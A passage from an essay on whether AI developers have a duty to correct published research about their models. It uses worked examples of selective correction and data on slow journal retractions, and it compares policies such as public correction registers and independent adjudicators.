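That answer works for a single correction but not for a series of them, because readers can't see the corrections a company chose not to make.

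Suppose researchers publish 100 papers about one developer's models. Twenty understate the model's score by 10 points, 20 overstate it by 10 points, and 60 are accurate. The developer gets 16 of the understatements fixed and 2 of the overstatements. Every correction is true. What remains is 4 papers that are 10 points too low and 18 that are 10 points too high:

(18 × 10 − 4 × 10) ÷ 100 = +1.4

| | Too low | Accurate | Too high | Average error | Average size of error |
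|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| After 16 upward and 2 downward corrections | 4 | 78 | 18 | +1.4 | 2.2 |
| After 9 corrections each way | 11 | 78 | 11 | 0 | 2.2 |

The selective corrections did some good, because a reader who picks a paper at random is now less likely to find an error. But someone who forms an impression from the whole literature, as a legislator's adviser might, now gets a flattering picture where it was accurate before, because 18 of the 22 papers that are still wrong favour the company. The last row shows that 18 corrections split evenly between errors that favour the company and errors that don't would have removed just as much error without creating the bias.

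Even-handedness means that an error has the same chance of correction whether it is too low or too high, so a developer should not always make equal numbers of corrections in each direction. Suppose 30 papers report scores that are too low and 10 report scores that are too high, all by the same amount, for an average error of −2 points. Correcting 10 of each would leave 20 low papers and no high ones, and the average would still be −2. Correcting half of each group, 15 and 5, takes the same effort and brings the average to −1.

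The second case may be closer to reality, since studies that praise AI also tend to use old models, though nobody knows the real proportions. A developer might then argue that it should correct only understatements. In the example, correcting 20 of them and none of the overstatements would bring the average to zero. But ten papers that overstate would remain, offset by ten that understate, and a hospital that relied on one of the overstatements would still buy the wrong product.

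A developer can show how it chose its corrections, although counting them wouldn't prove that it was even-handed. It could choose which claims to check before knowing the results, for example by taking the 50 most-cited papers about its models each year, and then publish every result, including the claims it confirmed. It would also have to look for both understatements and overstatements. Re-running a study with more tools and reasoning will mostly turn up understatements. To find overstatements, the developer has to look just as hard for leaked test questions, lenient marking and prompts tuned on the test itself.

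### Authority and dependence

A developer's reply may also persuade people partly because it carries the company's name. When the joke rebuttal of Apple's reasoning paper appeared, the trade publication RCR Wireless covered it under the headline "Anthropic fires back". It later added a note that the author worked elsewhere and had called the paper a joke. RCR Wireless conceded that this "changes the narrative, even if the arguments it makes are the same". If the arguments were the same, Anthropic's name was part of what made the original story persuasive.

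This is an anecdote, and the paper's mistakes were another reason to think less of it. Some readers also distrust anything a company says about its own product. The remedy for both groups is a reply that includes the prompts, answers and scores, so that readers can judge the evidence as well as its source.

Dependence on AI companies is a harder problem, because it can influence researchers before they publish. Those who need a company's credits, early access or cooperation have a reason to soften a finding, as Adan and colleagues warned. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* announced a randomised experiment by Bocconi University researchers in collaboration with OpenAI's economics team. Among more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT improved the quality of their work. OpenAI disclosed the collaboration, which doesn't show that the result is biased.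 But a researcher hoping for a similar partnership might hesitate before publishing a harsh study of ChatGPT. Independence doesn't guarantee quality either, as Wang and Fan's paper, written outside the company, showed.

A duty to correct could increase the pressure on researchers. If OpenAI had to answer every mistaken paper, a young academic who made an error could expect a public rebuttal from a company with far more staff and computing power. The best reply to this objection is that criticism is a normal part of publishing, and that the harm comes from threats to a researcher's access or reputation. A company can correct a scoring error without suggesting, as OpenEvidence did, that the researchers were dishonest. But a polite correction may still intimidate someone who will need the company's help later.

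Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, sees the imbalance as a reason for more outside research. She told Axios in February 2026 that the only checks on the development of AI systems are "internal to the firms themselves", and that this creates "enormous power asymmetries" between the firms and the people who study and regulate them. Her claim is too strong if taken literally, because METR had already published evaluations, some without any company's involvement, and SB 53 was law. But she is largely right about the evidence that matters most, since most close inspection of unreleased models depends on the developer's permission.

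If Powles is right that peer-reviewed studies are a scarce outside check, letting companies answer every study could weaken that check. But silence wouldn't necessarily protect it. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", and an outdated study gives regulators a poor check. Finlayson also said that companies put their effort into models that address observed problems. A better model may help users, but the mistaken claim about the old one stays in print.

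### Whether science corrects itself in time

Some would leave correction to the scientific community, where researchers repeat each other's tests, readers write to journals, and editors correct or retract papers. If this process works, a duty for developers to correct research about their models would add little except comments from a biased party.

Journals make it hard to correct published research. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 330 leading journals and found that 63% accepted critiques of their papers. The typical limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. Clinical medicine had the most active culture of criticism but tighter limits, at 400 words and four weeks. In *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (2005), the statistician Douglas Altman compared such deadlines to a "statute of limitations" that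 protects authors from having their methods exposed.

Even when journals accept critiques, few people write them. Of 2,066 articles published in 2018 by such journals, 39 (1.9%) had drawn at least one. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques and stood by their conclusions in 41 of those replies. Some of those authors were surely right, and critics may have published elsewhere, so these figures don't measure how many errors go uncorrected.

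Retraction is slow as well:

| Retractions studied | Median time from publication |
|---|---|
| 884 in clinical and translational research | 12 months |
| Rheumatology, all reasons | 18 months |
| Rheumatology, data errors | 13 months |
| 748 involving conflicts of interest | 948 days, or about 31 months |

The figures come from *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, *Retractions in Rheumatology* and *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*. The rheumatology study found no significant change in retraction speed since 2000. According to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a new family of models replaces the old one every six to nine months. At that rate, developers would replace the tested model once or twice in the year before a typical clinical retraction, and three to five times in 948 days. These medians also understate the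 delay, since they leave out every bad paper that no editor retracted.

The journal took 351 days to retract Wang and Fan's paper. Jacobs reports that Ilkka Tuomi, chief scientist at the company Meaning Processing, was an early critic, writing on LinkedIn that the paper pooled studies that weren't comparable. A circulated copy of the journal's *Retraction Note* credits two other people, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, with first raising the concerns that led to the retraction. Outsiders had found the problem without OpenAI's help, but the journal was slow to act.

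Retraction can't help when readers assume that an accurate paper about an old model describes current AI. Only a new test can update the paper's findings, and that test may also be out of date by the time it appears.

Defenders of self-correction have better examples outside the journals. Thomas Bloom corrected the Erdős claim within hours, and the Macquarie group tested OpenAI's objection to the ChatGPT Health study in a preprint. Both used public evidence. A developer can reasonably stay out of disputes that outsiders can settle this way. The case for a duty to correct is much stronger when only the developer has the model, the logs or the training data.

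### Five policies compared

A developer that accepts some responsibility for errors still has to choose a policy for handling them. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tested these policies against each other.

| Policy | Accuracy | Speed | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Errors last until someone else finds them | Depends on others | Authors face no pressure from the company | None for the developer; readers pay |
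| Public reply with data | Good for one claim, but selective over many | Days or weeks | Authors stay free; the company picks its targets | One re-run at a time |
| Public register of corrections in both directions | Good, if it includes confirmed claims | Weeks | The company runs it, but outsiders can check the pattern | Permanent staff and regular testing |
| Independent adjudicator | Best for disputed facts, given full access | Probably months | Highest, if neither side controls the money | High |
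| Review before publication | Catches errors before readers see them | Delays the paper | Lowest, because authors may soften findings | Low for the company; authors lose time |

Letting a company review a paper before publication can keep errors from circulating. If the company points out that the tester used the wrong snapshot of the model, the author can quickly fix the mistake. But the company can also use the time to prepare a publicity campaign, or to patch the product and announce that the finding is obsolete. A short comment period that the author is free to ignore would keep most of the benefit. Any power to delay or approve the paper would let the company police research about its own products.

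A public reply is the fastest way to correct an urgent error, such as a false report that a model's safety features work. But as the worked example shows, each reply can be honest while the replies as a whole are slanted. A register would expose that slant by listing each claim, the model snapshot, the re-run and the result, so that anyone could count how many entries helped the company.

Part of such a register already exists. Gringras and Salahshoor built FRONTIERLAG, a public web tool that takes a paper's identifier and shows how far the tested model was from the best one available. It doesn't show whether the paper's finding still holds, but a developer could add that by repeating the test. Gringras and Salahshoor chose not to single out any paper as a bad example because they blame the field's norms more than individuals. A register has to identify papers, but it could still avoid singling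 out authors for blame by using neutral labels such as "accurate for the model tested; not repeated on later models".

An adjudicator makes sense when the two sides disagree about evidence only one of them can see, as in the argument over whether mathematicians' drafts reached OpenAI's model. It would be wasteful for ordinary mistakes, because repeating tests on frontier models is expensive. The adjudicator would also need funding with no conditions from either side. It could save time if both sides agreed on the configuration and scoring before anyone ran the test.

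### Whether overstatement carries a stronger duty

Developers already have a reason to correct studies that make their products look bad. They have much less reason to correct errors that help them, so a duty to correct matters most for those errors. If customers buy a product because of a false belief, the company also profits from the error, which makes its silence harder to excuse. If the company made the false claim itself, it owes a correction because it caused the mistake.

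One objection is that rivals and critics will expose overstatements anyway, while only the developer will defend an underrated model. This is partly right, but rivals can expose only claims they can check, and nobody outside OpenAI could test the prerelease o3.

A rule that covers only overstatement would miss studies that understate a model's dangerous abilities, an error that can also benefit the developer. The duty should be strongest when the error benefits the developer and could do serious harm, whether the number is too high or too low. The standard of proof should be the same whether or not the error flatters the developer. Otherwise, developers could demand perfect evidence before admitting a flattering error but correct an unflattering one on a hunch.

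A lab has only a limited duty to correct a flattering paper by outsiders. OpenAI wasn't responsible for Wang and Fan's analysis, and it may have known no more about the flaws than other readers did. But it would have been wrong for OpenAI to use the paper to sell ChatGPT to schools after learning of the flaws. If its own data had contradicted the result, it should have said so.

### Staff who post in their own name

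Many corrections come from employees. In November 2025, Hongsup Shin wrote up a journal club's discussion of the Apple paper and treated the joke rebuttal as the work of Anthropic researchers. Someone he knew at Anthropic told him the rebuttal was satire, and Shin (2025) published a correction six days after the original post. The mistake had attributed to Anthropic researchers a defence of models like the company's own, so the employee was correcting an error that favoured the company. The message was private and concerned a plain fact, so it put no visible pressure on anyone.

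Requiring every employee to look for errors in both directions before posting would be unreasonable, because most would stop posting, especially at a company that has recently dismissed people over their outside communications. An employee who comments on research about the company's models should say where they work, avoid statements they know to be misleading, and correct their own mistakes as visibly as they made them. These ordinary obligations of honesty also apply on personal accounts.

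The company's duty is wider, and it shouldn't be able to avoid it by letting staff speak for it. A team member made OpenAI's re-run of the ChatGPT Health test public in a post on X. A reply like that uses the company's model and data, so the company should include it in its register and attach the evidence. A vice-president's post about the company's achievements, such as Kevin Weil's, should also count as a company statement.

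Personal posts can also add up to selective correction without anyone intending it. Suppose 50 employees each answer only the studies that strike them as unfair. People proud of their work will notice unfair criticism sooner than undeserved praise, so most of the replies will defend the product. The company can offset this by giving staff a way to report flattering errors internally, including errors they can't discuss publicly because of confidentiality. Once staff have reported an error, the company can no longer say it didn't know about it.
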